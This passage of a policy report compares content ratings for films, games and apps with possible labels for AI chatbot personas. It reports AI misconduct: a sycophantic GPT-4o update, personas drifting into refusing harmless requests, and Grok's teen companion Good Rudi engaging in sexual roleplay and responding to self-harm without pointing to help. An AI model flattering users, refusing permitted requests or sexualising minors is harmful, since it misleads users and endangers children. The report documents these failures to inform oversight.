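A changed questionnaire score doesn't necessarily mean changed behavior, either. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 100 personas through 11 life events and ran their checks on eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. On a 5-point scale, traits moved by an average of 0.10 to 0.24 points after an event, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 when the persona just retook the questionnaire. Most of the clear shifts kept their direction through three exchanges about something else. But the shifts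 barely correlated with changes in what the personas chose to do in concrete scenarios (correlations of 0.003 to 0.105). If a user tells a companion persona that it has lost its job, the persona may describe itself as more anxious but otherwise behave much as before.

Providers can't know in advance what each user will write or save, so a label can't describe the chatbot each user ends up with. But providers know, or can find out, which instruction usually takes precedence when two conflict, and a label can include that rule. OpenAI already does this when it warns that a saved memory may override a preset.

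### Edits by the provider

A provider knows when it is about to edit a persona, but may not know what the edit will do. According to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted only a week, and many users called it unusable. Even an accurate announcement of the planned change would presumably not have warned users about the flattery.

Testing an edit to a persona before release is fairly simple. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) compared the old and new versions of a persona in the same situations, and raters scored how fully each reply showed the behavior the edit was meant to produce. One set of edits raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.96, and another raised it from 0.82 to 0.87. In two other sets, the old version already scored 1.00, so the edits could not raise it. This method would let a provider update the label on the same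 day as the persona. However, it measures only intended changes, so it would miss a side effect like the goblins and their spread to other personas.

### A new model underneath

A persona's name and prompt can stay the same while the model that interprets them changes. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), commercial models are retired and replaced roughly every 12 months. Companies that build on another firm's model usually get a published retirement date, but *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) warns that a deployed model can also change without announcement.

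Companion users had this experience when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025. Those interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) missed GPT-4o's humor and spontaneity, and they generally thought an outside force had changed their companion. Others complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had built. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

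The obvious experiment would be to run one persona's prompt on a model and on its successor, and compare the replies. Researchers have mostly measured neighboring things. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) noted that keeping a persona consistent through updates had received little attention, and the best evidence still concerns defaults and general abilities:

- *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored the default personality of successive models on 40 traits. The average of the largest differences was 0.26 among three ChatGPT versions, and 0.13 in both the Gemini and the Anthropic families.
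- *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) put 900 test items to models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. Even where the average score improved, up to 8.3% of the items got reliably worse.
- *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) rated how steadily models kept up a character within a session. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same, at 4.81 and 4.86, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.29, below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 4.71.

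Some updates change little. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores held steady for about four months and across two versions. In *Stable Personas* (2026), personas described themselves consistently whichever model was used, but the models differed in how intensely they expressed the persona. If selectable personas behave like this, one labelled "Sassy" would probably still be sassy after an update, but perhaps much more or less so.

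A provider usually knows when it will replace the model behind its personas, but it can find out how the change affects them only by running them on the new model. A label can describe a persona's behavior only on models that already exist, so naming the tested version lets users know when the description may be out of date and needs a new test.

### Drift toward safer behavior

A provider might reply that fading toward the default is not a serious problem, because the default is the version it has tested most. The refusal results partly support this. A character that would have answered a dangerous question at the start may refuse it an hour later, and few people would call that a harm. A label warning that the character often answers such questions would overstate the risk in long conversations, which errs on the side of caution.

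It would still be a failed prediction, and other failures are less welcome. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that is supposed to teach by asking questions. As it drifts, it may start giving correct answers to a student who chose it to avoid being told them. Some of the extra refusals after long interviews were also of harmless requests, such as the one about the TV show. A refusal at round 102 also doesn't help a user who got a dangerous answer to their first message.

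The harm from drift therefore depends on which behavior fades and who was relying on it. If Cynical loses its sarcasm after twenty questions about spreadsheets, most users won't mind. Drift is more harmful to a user who chose Candid to find flaws in a business plan, because if the objections stop halfway through, the later pages will look sound.

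## How film and game boards rate finished works

A film stops changing before anyone rates it, so its label can't become inaccurate through later changes to the film, and a boxed game is nearly as stable. Researchers have also had decades to compare the boards' labels with the works. Films and games are therefore good cases for studying how accurate a label can be when the examiner has the finished product.

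### Film boards

In the United States, films get their ratings from the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), a division of the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big studios. The five ratings run from G, for all ages, to NC-17, for adults only. CARA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require every rater to be a parent with no other ties to the entertainment industry. New raters must have a child between five and 15, and they serve for up to seven years. CARA keeps most of their names secret to protect them from pressure.

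The raters watch the finished film, and each fills in a preliminary ballot before they discuss it. Once they agree on a rating, each writes down the content that made it necessary. They estimate what most American parents would think, which may differ from their own view. A few rules are almost mechanical. A single use of one of the harsher sexual swearwords means at least a PG-13, which strongly cautions parents of children under 13. A second use means an R unless two thirds of the raters vote for an exception. An R bars children under 17 who come without an adult.

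CARA also gives every film rated above G a descriptor, such as "sexual content", based on those ballots. The descriptor covers only content strong enough to justify the rating. A film rated R for sexual content may also be violent, as long as the violence alone would have earned a PG-13 or lower. The descriptor doesn't state this limit, so a parent could mistake it for a full list of the film's content.

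The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) employs compliance officers to rate films, rather than a panel of parents. They watch cinema films in teams of two and decide by consensus, and often more than one team sees controversial material, according to the BBFC's *How films get classified*. The board spoke to 12,000 people in 2023 to find out what the public considers acceptable at each age, according to its *What We Do*.

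The company that wants the rating pays for it. The BBFC charges by the minute, which comes to about £800 for a film of average length, according to its *How we rate films*. CARA's fee rises with the film's cost and the company's revenue. Only the producer or distributor can appeal a CARA rating, and only to ask for the next less restrictive one. Most seats on the appeals board belong to studios, cinema chains and other film companies, though overturning a rating takes a two-thirds vote that it was "clearly erroneous". According to CARA (2017), there were usually fewer than a dozen appeals a year, out of 800 to 900 films. CARA announced that the board overturned the R for *Asteroid City* in 2023 and upheld the one for *The 4:30 Movie* in 2024.

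A parent who thinks a rating is too lenient cannot appeal it, so every successful appeal makes the ratings milder. The Motion Picture Association's *G is for Golden* (2018) reports that filmmakers accepted the overwhelming majority of nearly 30,000 ratings over 50 years. That is weak evidence that the ratings were accurate, since filmmakers have little reason to complain about a rating that is too mild, and they can respond to a strict one by cutting the offending scene and resubmitting.

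British ratings have legal force in cinemas, which need a licence from the local authority, and on discs, which fall under the Video Recordings Act 1984. Streaming services use them voluntarily. American ratings are also voluntary, except that the association's members must submit their cinema films. But the association owns the rating symbols as trademarks, so a distributor can't print "PG" on a poster without permission. CARA can revoke a rating, and it can suspend a distributor from the system for up to 90 days.

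CARA's rules also require every copy of a film to be identical to the one the raters saw. A different cut needs its own rating. If that rating differs from the original's, the distributor must normally withdraw the original from cinemas for 90 days before releasing the new cut, so the public doesn't confuse the two. CARA may keep a copy of the rated version to check against what cinemas show.

### Game boards

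Games are harder to inspect because what happens depends on the player. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the American games industry set up in 1994, doesn't have its raters play a game before rating it. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that many games last 50 hours or more and that players can take them in many different directions.

According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire and sends a video. The questionnaire covers content such as violence and gambling, the context of that content, the game's rewards and how much control the player has. The video must show typical play and the most extreme content. The publisher must also disclose relevant material that the game locks away from players, as *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* famously did. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend an age category,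 content descriptors and notices about features such as purchases. The publisher then accepts the rating or changes the game and starts the process again.

The ESRB's process relies heavily on the publisher's honesty. It may have testers play the game after release, and it can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content. Getting a rating is voluntary, but console makers and some large retailers won't accept a game without one. An older account, bit-tech's *The Ratings Game*, put the publisher's fee at $2,000 to $3,000 and described an appeals board made up largely of industry executives.

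Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) rates games for 38 countries as suitable from age 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. It also starts with a questionnaire, but administrators at two organizations, one Dutch and one British, play the game before issuing the final rating. PEGI's director described this process at a briefing recorded in Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026). Publishers need a PEGI rating to release a game on the main consoles, but Apple and the PC game store Steam are not part of the system. PEGI has had legal responsibility for game ratings in the UK since 2012, according to Esports Legal News' *PEGI 2026 Compliance Guide* (2026).

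PEGI can fine publishers up to €500,000, though its actual fines can be much smaller. In 2023 it found that Activision Blizzard had not disclosed the loot boxes in *Diablo Immortal*, which are purchases whose contents the buyer discovers only after paying. PEGI fined the company €5,000, a very small sum for a publisher of that size, and required it to correct its store listings, as GamesIndustry.biz reported in *Activision Blizzard, Plaion fined for not disclosing loot boxes*.

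### Content that descriptors left out

In *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, Harvard researchers Haninger and Thompson (2004) tested the ESRB's descriptors by playing the games. They randomly sampled 81 of the 396 console games rated T, for "Teen", in the United States by April 2001, played each for at least an hour and compared what they saw with the descriptors on the box. In 39 games (48%), they found content that could have warranted a descriptor but didn't have one.

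The omissions varied by type of content. Of the 79 games with intentional violence, 77 had a violence descriptor, but only one of the 12 games that showed alcohol, tobacco or other drugs had a matching descriptor. Only seven games had a descriptor for something the researchers didn't see, and they might have seen it if they had played for longer.

A later study by the same group covered games rated M, for players aged 17 and over. Thompson, Tepichin and Haninger played a random quarter of the 147 M-rated console games and found unlabelled content in 81% of them, according to the Harvard Gazette (2006). HealthDay's *Video Games Labels May Omit Some Violent Content* reports 45 examples in 29 games.

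*Statement by ESRB President Patricia E. Vance* (Vance, 2006) replied to the second study on the day it came out, pointing out that 97% of the violent games had a violence descriptor. Vance argued that descriptors explain why a game got its rating and were never meant to list everything in it, and that buyers of M-rated games should already expect strong language and sexual content. She also objected that an hour of play is too short.

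Vance is right that the studies partly measured a disagreement about what descriptors are for. Her complaint about the hour of play is weaker, because longer play could only have turned up more unlabelled content. If buyers take a missing descriptor to mean that the content is absent, the ESRB's intentions don't help them much. The descriptors on these boxes were good evidence of what a game contained but poor evidence of what it didn't.

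Vance argued more convincingly that raters who played through every game might miss relevant content. A publisher knows where its worst scenes are and can put them all on one video.

### Ages that parents disputed

A different test is whether parents would choose the same age. Walsh and Gentile (2001), in *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, recruited 55 adults, mostly parents or grandparents, through newspaper advertisements. In panels of at least five, they judged 276 films and 166 games, along with television shows, released, sold or aired between 1997 and 1999. For each age group they marked a product as suitable, as needing caution or as not recommended:

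| Industry rating | Age group judged | Suitable | Caution | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films rated G (all ages) | 3–7 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Films rated PG (parental guidance) | 8–12 | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| Films rated PG-13 | 13–17 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Films rated R | 13–17 | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Games rated E (everyone) | 3–7 | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Games rated T | 13–17 | 43% | 39% | 18% |
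| Games rated M | 13–17 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The panels mostly agreed with the industry about adult products and often disagreed about products for teenagers. Walsh and Gentile concluded that the ratings were too lenient, but they counted every "caution" as a failure, which seems harsh. Only 8% of PG-13 films and 18% of T-rated games got the worst mark for teenagers.

The researchers also worked for an institute that published its own ratings, made by these same panels. When the institute surveyed randomly chosen parents, 87% agreed with its ratings. Vance cited research in which parents agreed with the ESRB's ratings 82% of the time. Parents mostly agreed with both sets of ratings, even though the panels called fewer than half of the ESRB's T-rated games suitable for teenagers. Perhaps parents will agree with almost any reasonable rating they are shown. If so, a provider that asks users whether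 a persona's label seems right will learn very little about the label's accuracy.

### Ratings that changed meaning

The meaning of a rating can also change over time. Thompson and Fumie Yokota compared the ratings of 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003 with descriptions on two independent review sites. They found that by the end of the period, PG films had more violence and sex, PG-13 films had more violence, sex and profanity, and R films had more sex and profanity. Esensten gives an example in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*. *The Santa Clause* was rated PG in 1994, but its 2002 sequel was rated G despite having more violence and sex.

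Smoking appeared in 79% of the films, but the board never gave it as a reason for a rating, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* (2004).

Jack Valenti, who had created the rating system in 1968, called the study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards had not changed. This is a reasonable defense of the board, since its rules require it to follow the current values of American parents. It is less helpful to a father who expects a new PG-13 film to be like the ones he remembers from his youth.

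A later test supports only part of the Harvard finding. *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* coded violence and sex in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. Films that would once have got an R for violence increasingly got a PG-13, but the same wasn't true of sex. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the increase in violence, which both found, is the safer conclusion.

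### A newer test with loot boxes

Whether a game sells loot boxes is close to a matter of fact, while reasonable people can disagree about how much violence is too much for a 12-year-old. The ESRB and PEGI both announced a label for loot boxes in April 2020. Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, found that of 66 games rated by both boards, 40 (60.6%) had the label from only one.

Most of that gap arose because the ESRB labelled only new submissions, while PEGI also invited publishers to update older games. Xiao removed those cases and a few others, which left 31 games. Five of them (16.1%) involved errors, four by the ESRB and one by PEGI. The ESRB admitted only one of its four errors. The method would miss any game that both boards had failed to label, so the true error rate could be higher.

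One of the errors was the missing loot-box label on *Genshin Impact*, a popular game built around paying for random characters. The ESRB added the label after Xiao's inquiry and explained that its post-release testing had concentrated on content that might change an age rating or a content descriptor. The loot-box label affected neither. Similarly, the parts of a persona label that have no consequences may be the ones that nobody checks.

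### PEGI's move to functions

Until 2026, loot boxes didn't affect PEGI's age ratings either. A football game that sold random packs of player cards could be rated 3, with a notice about purchases. For games submitted from 1 June 2026, PEGI ties certain features to a minimum age, as set out in its slides (PEGI (2026)) and a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird:

| Feature | Minimum age |
|---|---|
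| Rewards for coming back, such as daily quests or login streaks | 7 |
| Loss of content or progress for players who stay away | 12 |
| Offers limited in time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default |
| Loot boxes and other paid random items | 16, sometimes 18 |
| Tradeable crypto items that players need in order to play | 18 |
| Chat with no way to block or report anyone | 18 |

PEGI's age rating for the *EA Sports FC* football games will probably rise from 3 to 16 because of their card packs, according to PC Gamer's *Europe's game rating agency takes aim at in-app purchases, loot boxes*. PEGI also planned to start reclassifying existing games on 1 October. It can reclassify games with loot boxes fairly easily, but it has no record of which older games pressure players to return.

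PEGI made the change partly because parents said they worried more about screen time and spending than about content. PEGI had less evidence for the exact ages. Academics told it there was no hard proof that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling, and it still chose 16 for them. That age may well be sensible, but it rests on PEGI's judgment of how much risk is acceptable.

Germany's board, the USK, had made similar changes in 2023. Its managing director, Elisabeth Secker, reported that at least one of the new criteria applied to about 30% of submitted games, and that about a third of those got a higher age rating as a result. The new criteria therefore raised the rating of roughly one submitted game in ten. Secker called the effect "visible and impactful", which is true of the ratings, but these figures don't show whether children spent less money.

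The USK also let publishers avoid the higher rating by keeping spending off until a parent turned it on. In two years, publishers did this for one game. PEGI now offers a similar option, which would lower the rating of a game with limited-time deals from 12 to 7. Publishers presumably earn more from leaving spending on than they lose from a higher rating, so a lower rating may be too small a reward for a safer default.

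The ESRB has no plans to follow PEGI. A spokesperson told PC Gamer that parents want to know about purchases and online chat, but that letting features unrelated to content affect the age category could confuse them. The concern has some merit, since a PEGI 16 can now mean random card packs in a football game or violence in a war game. But a parent who looks only at the ESRB's age category would miss its separate notice about purchases. PEGI prints descriptors next to the number, so a parent who reads both can at least find out the reason for the rating.

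### What carries over to personas

CARA can require every copy of a film to be identical to the rated one. No provider could promise the same of a persona, because each conversation is generated as the user has it. A board could review a hundred conversations with a companion persona without seeing how it would respond to a lonely teenager.

The ESRB's shortcut of reviewing footage of a game's most extreme scenes also fails for personas. A game publisher can film those scenes because its staff made them, but a persona's provider can only send a board the worst replies it has found so far, and may not know what else the persona will write. OpenAI, for example, had to investigate why its models kept mentioning goblins.

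A persona's functions are much easier to inspect. An examiner could find out in an afternoon whether a companion can send pictures, sell things, message the user first or remember earlier conversations, and whether the user can report it. PEGI's criteria are a good model for writing rules about these functions. Its staff found it difficult to define what makes a game addictive, so they chose to check whether a player who stays away loses anything. For a companion, an examiner might check whether it messages someone who hasn't opened the app for a few days, or whether the user loses a relationship level by taking a holiday.

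Sarcasm, flattery and bad advice are tendencies, so examiners would have to hold many conversations with a persona and count how often each occurs. A panel of parents or users could still judge whether the results suit a 13-year-old, much as CARA's raters judge a film. But while "strong language" on a film describes words that every audience will hear, on a persona it could only mean that the persona swore in some share of the test conversations, and testers may not talk to it the way its users do.

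## How app stores rate products from the developer's own answers

Examining a product takes time, even when the examiner only checks its functions, and the game rating boards no longer have enough of it. PEGI used to license around 1,500 games a year and now gets about that many every day, according to the meeting record from Better Internet for Kids. There are even more personas, and Character.AI has 18 million characters. Examining them at 1,500 a day would take almost 33 years, and users would keep writing new ones in the meantime.

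App stores use self-declared age ratings. The developer answers a questionnaire about the product, and software computes the rating from the answers. Nobody else needs to look at the product first.

### From answers to an age

Google Play, the main store for Android phones, uses the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) system. IARC's members include PEGI, Germany's USK and boards in the United States and Australia. The developer fills in one questionnaire, and the system turns the answers into a rating for each region under that region's rules. Americans see an ESRB category such as Teen, while most Europeans see a PEGI age. The member boards can check an app later and correct its rating. Google describes the ratings as the responsibility of developers and IARC, and warns that they don't tell users whether an app was designed for a particular age.

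Apple runs its own system. As Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* explains, developers report what sensitive content an app has, how often it appears, and whether the app has features such as messaging or parental controls. Apple then computes a rating of 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+, which the developer may raise. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* lists the age that goes with each answer. These entries matter most for personas:

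| Content or feature | If infrequent | If frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity or crude humor | 9+ | 13+ |
| Mature or suggestive themes | 9+ | 16+ |
| Medical or treatment information | 13+ | 16+ |
| Sexual content or nudity, not explicit | 13+ | 18+ |
| Dating features or a romantic companion | 18+ | 18+ |

In effect, an app gets the highest age rating attached to any of the developer's answers. Suppose a chatbot's only persona swears occasionally. The developer declares infrequent profanity, and the app is rated 9+. If the developer makes the persona swear constantly and reports the change, the rating rises to 13+. If the developer then adds a character who acts as the user's girlfriend, the rating becomes 18+, and the swearing no longer affects it.

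The same answer can also produce different age ratings in different countries. Apple rates an app with loot boxes 9+ in most countries, 16+ in Australia and 18 in Brazil, while in South Korea loot boxes are acceptable for all ages. PEGI's new minimum for them is 16. The app is identical everywhere, so a parent will learn more about what is in it from the words "loot boxes" than from any of these ratings.

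Apple's reviewers can correct a rating before an app or update is released. In 2023 they objected when the email app BlueMail, rated 4+, added a ChatGPT feature for writing messages. They worried that it could produce content unsuitable for children and asked the developer to raise the rating to 17+ or filter the content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older App Store* (2023). The developer replied that the app already had a filter. National authorities can also overrule Apple's rating. South Korea's games board can issue a different rating for a game, and Brazil's justice ministry can replace a self-declared rating with an official one.

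Apple also prohibits apps from misrepresenting themselves during review and changing afterwards. It tightened the rule's wording in 2026, according to its developer news bulletin *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. The rule targets deliberate deception, such as an app that reveals a tool for making fake nudes only after approval. It fits personas less well because a provider can rewrite a persona's system prompt on its own servers without submitting a new version of the app, and it isn't obvious that a more flirtatious prompt counts as a new feature.

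### What counts as frequent

Apple defines "infrequent" and "frequent" without giving rates. A game's developer can count the scenes that contain swearing, but how often a chatbot swears depends on what users write and which persona they pick. The news site 9to5Mac reported that Apple has told developers to include "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when they judge how often sensitive content appears. This still leaves open what they should count.

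ChatGPT's retired Nerdy preset produced 2.5% of the chatbot's responses. If Nerdy had sworn in every reply and no other persona had sworn at all, one ChatGPT response in 40 would have contained swearing. A developer who measured swearing as a share of all responses could have called it infrequent in good faith, even though anyone who selected Nerdy would have seen it in every reply.

The developer's choice of word in the answers changes the rating by four years for profanity and determines whether an app with sexual content is rated 13+ or 18+.

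Apple's categories also cover the kind and amount of content, but not its quality. A developer declares how often an app gives medical information, but not how often that information is wrong. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more medical errors than the originals but would have received the same rating. Apple's list has no entry for flattery or for a companion that discourages the user from seeing friends.

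### The companion rule of November 2026

Until recently the list had no entry for companions. Apple now requires developers to declare "Dating and Relationships", a category that covers dating features and any "virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Apps in this category get an age rating of at least 18+. Apple added the question to the questionnaire on 16 November 2026. Developers must answer it when they next update an app or change their other answers, and by 12 January 2027 for every app in the store.

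Apple has not announced what will happen to apps that miss the deadline (Šimková, 2026, *Seznamky a romantičtí AI společníci dostanou v App Storu 18+*). When Apple last expanded the questionnaire, developers who missed the 31 January 2026 deadline couldn't update their apps until they had answered. A similar penalty seems likely this time.

Since February 2026, Apple has blocked users in Brazil, Australia and Singapore from downloading apps rated 18+ unless it has confirmed that they are adults, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. Elsewhere, more depends on parents. Šimková writes that a child's phone will automatically hide these apps if parents have set up its content restrictions correctly.

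The rule is easier to apply than a question about frequency because it mostly concerns a function of the app. Anyone can open the menu and check whether it offers a boyfriend persona. Apple's definition also covers exchanges "whether scripted or generated", so a developer can't avoid the rule by saying that the model generated the romantic dialogue.

It is unclear whether an app contains a romantic companion if its characters flirt when their makers never intended any romance, as some on Character.AI did in the middle of family stories. The developer answers that question first, and has a commercial reason to say no. A companion that is only a friend falls outside the rule, even if a lonely 14-year-old talks to it for five hours a day.

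A more basic limitation is that Apple rates the whole app. One romantic character makes the app 18+, even if another persona only explains fractions. Сизов (2026), in *Apple обмежує доступ до ШІ додатків для знайомств*, raises the question of apps in which companions are one feature among many, and mentions Character.AI, Replika and xAI. An 18+ rating may suit such an app as a whole but be wrong for most of its personas. Parents learn that something inside is for adults, but not which persona it is or how hard it is to reach. The rating does give the provider a reason to move its companions into a separate app, which would make both apps' labels more informative.

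Google's rule for dating instead depends on the app's core purpose. Google's *Age-Restricted Content and Functionality* requires apps whose core purpose is dating to block minors, but may exempt apps with incidental dating features. To qualify for the exemption, developers must keep minors away from those features, according to Google's *Requirements for apps with incidental dating or matchmaking features*. A similar rule for personas would let a homework helper keep a low rating if the developer blocked minors from a romantic character in the same app. This would rate the homework helper more fairly, but children's safety would depend on how well the block worked.

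Stores could also rate individual items within an app. Roblox, a platform on which users make and share games, is about to adopt the IARC system, and PEGI ratings will then appear on its individual games. In principle, the creator of a chatbot character could fill in a questionnaire in the same way. This would require little from the platform, and users would get a label for the specific character they choose. But the answers would be less reliable than a game maker's, because creators can't fully control their bots.

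### Audits of the ratings

The best-known count of doubtful ratings comes from a 2024 review for two child-safety groups, Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action. Their researcher reviewed as many apps in Apple's store as possible in 24 hours, about 800 according to 9to5Mac. The review focused on apps rated 4+, 9+ or 12+ in categories with a history of problems, which were chat, beauty, dieting, internet access and games. More than 200 had content or features that the groups considered worrying for those ages, including chats with strangers and AI girlfriends, according to Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent*. People had downloaded the flagged apps more than 550 million times in total, according to Digital Trends.

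The groups objected to about a quarter of the apps reviewed, but that doesn't mean a quarter of Apple's ratings are wrong. The store has nearly two million apps, and the researcher deliberately looked where problems were likely. The groups also applied their own standard, so a diet app could follow Apple's rules and still worry them. A rating of 12+ or lower is harder to defend for an AI girlfriend app.

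Reviewing 800 apps in 24 hours also leaves less than two minutes for each, even without breaks. A reviewer can notice in that time that an app offers a girlfriend, but can't find out how a persona behaves an hour into a conversation. The review could easily have missed ratings that were wrong about such behavior.

Apple says that developers choose the ratings, but that it reviews apps and regularly rejects those whose content or features don't match, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Digital-safety advocates take aim at Apple’s App Store age ratings* (2024). This is compatible with what the groups found, since Apple could reject many apps and still let 200 through.

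A correct rating also has to be enforced to protect anyone. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined how Apple and Google applied their ratings to children under 13 and to teenagers, and found that 13-year-olds could download 17+ apps from Apple's store by clicking a box to confirm they were 17. The new age checks for 18+ apps should make this harder in the three countries that have them.

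Ratings can also change without being noticed by the parents who rely on them. In a July 2026 letter to Apple, US Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) cited a report that YouTube's rating had dropped from 17+ to 12+ in early 2024 without a clear justification. Families who had blocked 17+ apps to keep YouTube off a child's phone lost that protection. Ossoff asked how many Apple employees work on the accuracy of ratings, how many complaints about wrong ratings the company had received in the past year, and how it measures whether the system works. He sent a similar inquiry to Google, according to his office's *Sen. Ossoff Launches Inquiry into App Store Age Ratings*. Figures like these, together with a check of randomly chosen apps, would show much more about the accuracy of ratings than a 24-hour search of the riskiest categories.

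### Grok's companions

In 2025 xAI added animated companions to its general-purpose chatbot, Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious character who would take part in sexual roleplay. Grok had a 12+ rating in Apple's store at the time, which 9to5Mac called inconsistent with Ani's behavior. By January 2026 the rating was 13+ at Apple and Teen on Google Play. The change from 12+ to 13+ probably had nothing to do with Ani, because Apple had since introduced a new scale that has no 12+ rating.

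Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Grok and @grok on X* (2026). Testers created accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried the iPhone app, the website and Grok's account on the social network X. They used free and paid plans, with Kids Mode, Grok's setting for children, both on and off. They avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know.

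The age gate hardly worked. The website didn't ask for an age, so a child could open every companion there. The app asked but accepted whatever the user entered. Teenagers who told the truth got the ordinary chat, voice modes for stories and trivia, and one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. (Adults also got Bad Rudi.)

In long conversations, Good Rudi, the companion meant for young users, began answering in the voices of the adult companions and engaging in sexual roleplay, even with Kids Mode on. Other safeguards in Kids Mode failed too. Testers using an account for a 14-year-old got a demeaning joke about obese people and language that made light of sexual assault, and the image generator still produced sexualized pictures. When testers brought up self-harm or family conflict, the companions, including the one for teenagers, often offered more companionship instead of suggesting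 a parent or a crisis line.

These failures show that Good Rudi could turn into an adult companion, but not how many teenagers would see it happen. They also describe Grok only as it was in January 2026. Even without a rate, a failure like this in ordinary use is damning for a character offered to 13-year-olds.

Good Rudi is also an unusual case of persona drift. It became more like the personas that xAI had reserved for adults, whereas the characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested faded toward the default. A developer who fills in a questionnaire from the persona's instructions would not know about this drift, and a reviewer who chats with Good Rudi for ten minutes probably wouldn't either. xAI may therefore have believed that Good Rudi suited teenagers, but it can't have believed that Ani did, since its own app withheld her from anyone who said they were under 18.

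xAI's terms of service come closest to an answer. They set a minimum age of 13, require parental permission up to 17, and warn that "depending on how a user interacts with the Service", it may contain suggestive dialogue, coarse language, sexual situations or violence. The warning is true, but it covers so much that a parent can't tell Good Rudi from Ani. Common Sense Media calls the company's response to safety concerns dismissive. In a related scandal, over Grok's editing of photographs to undress real people, xAI and X blamed users' requests and "adversarial hacking", and then restricted the feature.

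Apple's age rating for xAI's *Grok* rose, and by June 2026 the store page listed it as 16+. That rating comes from the "frequent" label for mature or suggestive themes, since the "infrequent" label for sexual content gives only 13+. If xAI had chosen "frequent" for sexual content too, Grok would have been rated 18+. The same page advertises Ani as a charmer who "blushes and sends hearts as your bond grows".

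On Google Play, xAI's *Grok* still had a Teen rating in May 2026, with the note "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised", which would fit almost any chatbot. Protect Young Eyes' *Grok App Review* listed the same Teen rating in July, along with Apple's unchanged 16+. Under Apple's new rule, xAI has until 12 January 2027 to declare its companions. It is hard to see how xAI could describe the companion Ani accurately and keep the 16+ rating.

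### One chatbot with two ratings

Character.AI's ratings are even further apart. In May 2026 *Character AI* was rated 18+ in Apple's store and Teen on Google Play. Protect Young Eyes had already called the two ratings misleading when Apple's was 17+.

The descriptors on Apple's page don't explain why its rating, 18+, is higher than IARC's. Every kind of sensitive content listed, from profanity to sexual content, is marked "infrequent", and the highest age that any of those answers produces is 13+. The developer presumably used its right to set a higher rating. If so, the 18+ reflects whom the developer wants as customers on iPhones, and a parent won't find the reason for it in the descriptors.

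Apple's page also notes that some content "may be rated higher" and that the developer manages access to it. It is unclear what a parent should make of this, because Apple has no rating above 18+ and doesn't allow content beyond that level in its store. The listing declares age checks and parental controls inside the app. What a 13-year-old can do on Character.AI therefore depends largely on how those controls work, which a parent can't learn from either the 18+ or the Teen rating.

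## Whether parents and other users understand labels

A rating such as Character.AI's 18+ can help a parent only if they know it exists, understand what it means, use it when making a choice, and can predict from it what the product will do. Rating bodies tend to publish how many people have heard of a rating and how many use it. Those figures are often high, but people can use a label regularly and still misread it.

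American television ratings show how far apart these four steps can be. The industry began showing age ratings in January 1997. Critics objected that an age rating didn't explain why a show had received it, so in October the industry added letters for sex, violence, language and suggestive dialogue, according to *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*, a report for the US Congress (Figliola, 2008). Parents can read the symbols on the screen or program the V-chip, a device in the television set, to block shows with certain ratings.

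### Hearing of a rating and knowing what it means

In May and June 2001, pollsters telephoned 800 parents of children aged 2 to 17 for the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001). The foundation is a health-policy nonprofit, and its survey is especially useful because it asked parents to explain the symbols. Of these parents, 85% had heard of the ratings and 56% had used them. Their knowledge of the eleven symbols was much patchier:

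| Symbol | Meaning | Asked of parents with children aged | Could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV-PG | Parental guidance suggested | 2–17 | 74% |
| TV-G | General audience | 2–17 | 63% |
| TV-14 | May be unsuitable under 14 | 2–17 | 62% |
| V | Violence | 2–17 | 62% |
| S | Sexual content | 2–17 | 52% |
| L | Coarse language | 2–17 | 50% |
| TV-MA | Mature audience only | 2–17 | 47% |
| TV-Y7 | For children of 7 and over | 2–6 | 43% |
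| TV-Y | For all children | 2–6 | 31% |
| FV | Fantasy violence | 2–6 | 14% |
| D | Suggestive dialogue | 2–17 | 5% |

These percentages include the roughly one parent in seven who had never heard of the ratings. Leaving them out raises the figure for D only from 5% to about 6%.

Misunderstanding a label can be worse than not knowing what it means. One in ten parents of young children thought that TV-Y7 meant a show was for children under seven, and 7% of all parents made the same mistake about TV-14. A parent who misreads TV-Y7 this way might choose a show for a five-year-old because of the label meant to warn against it.

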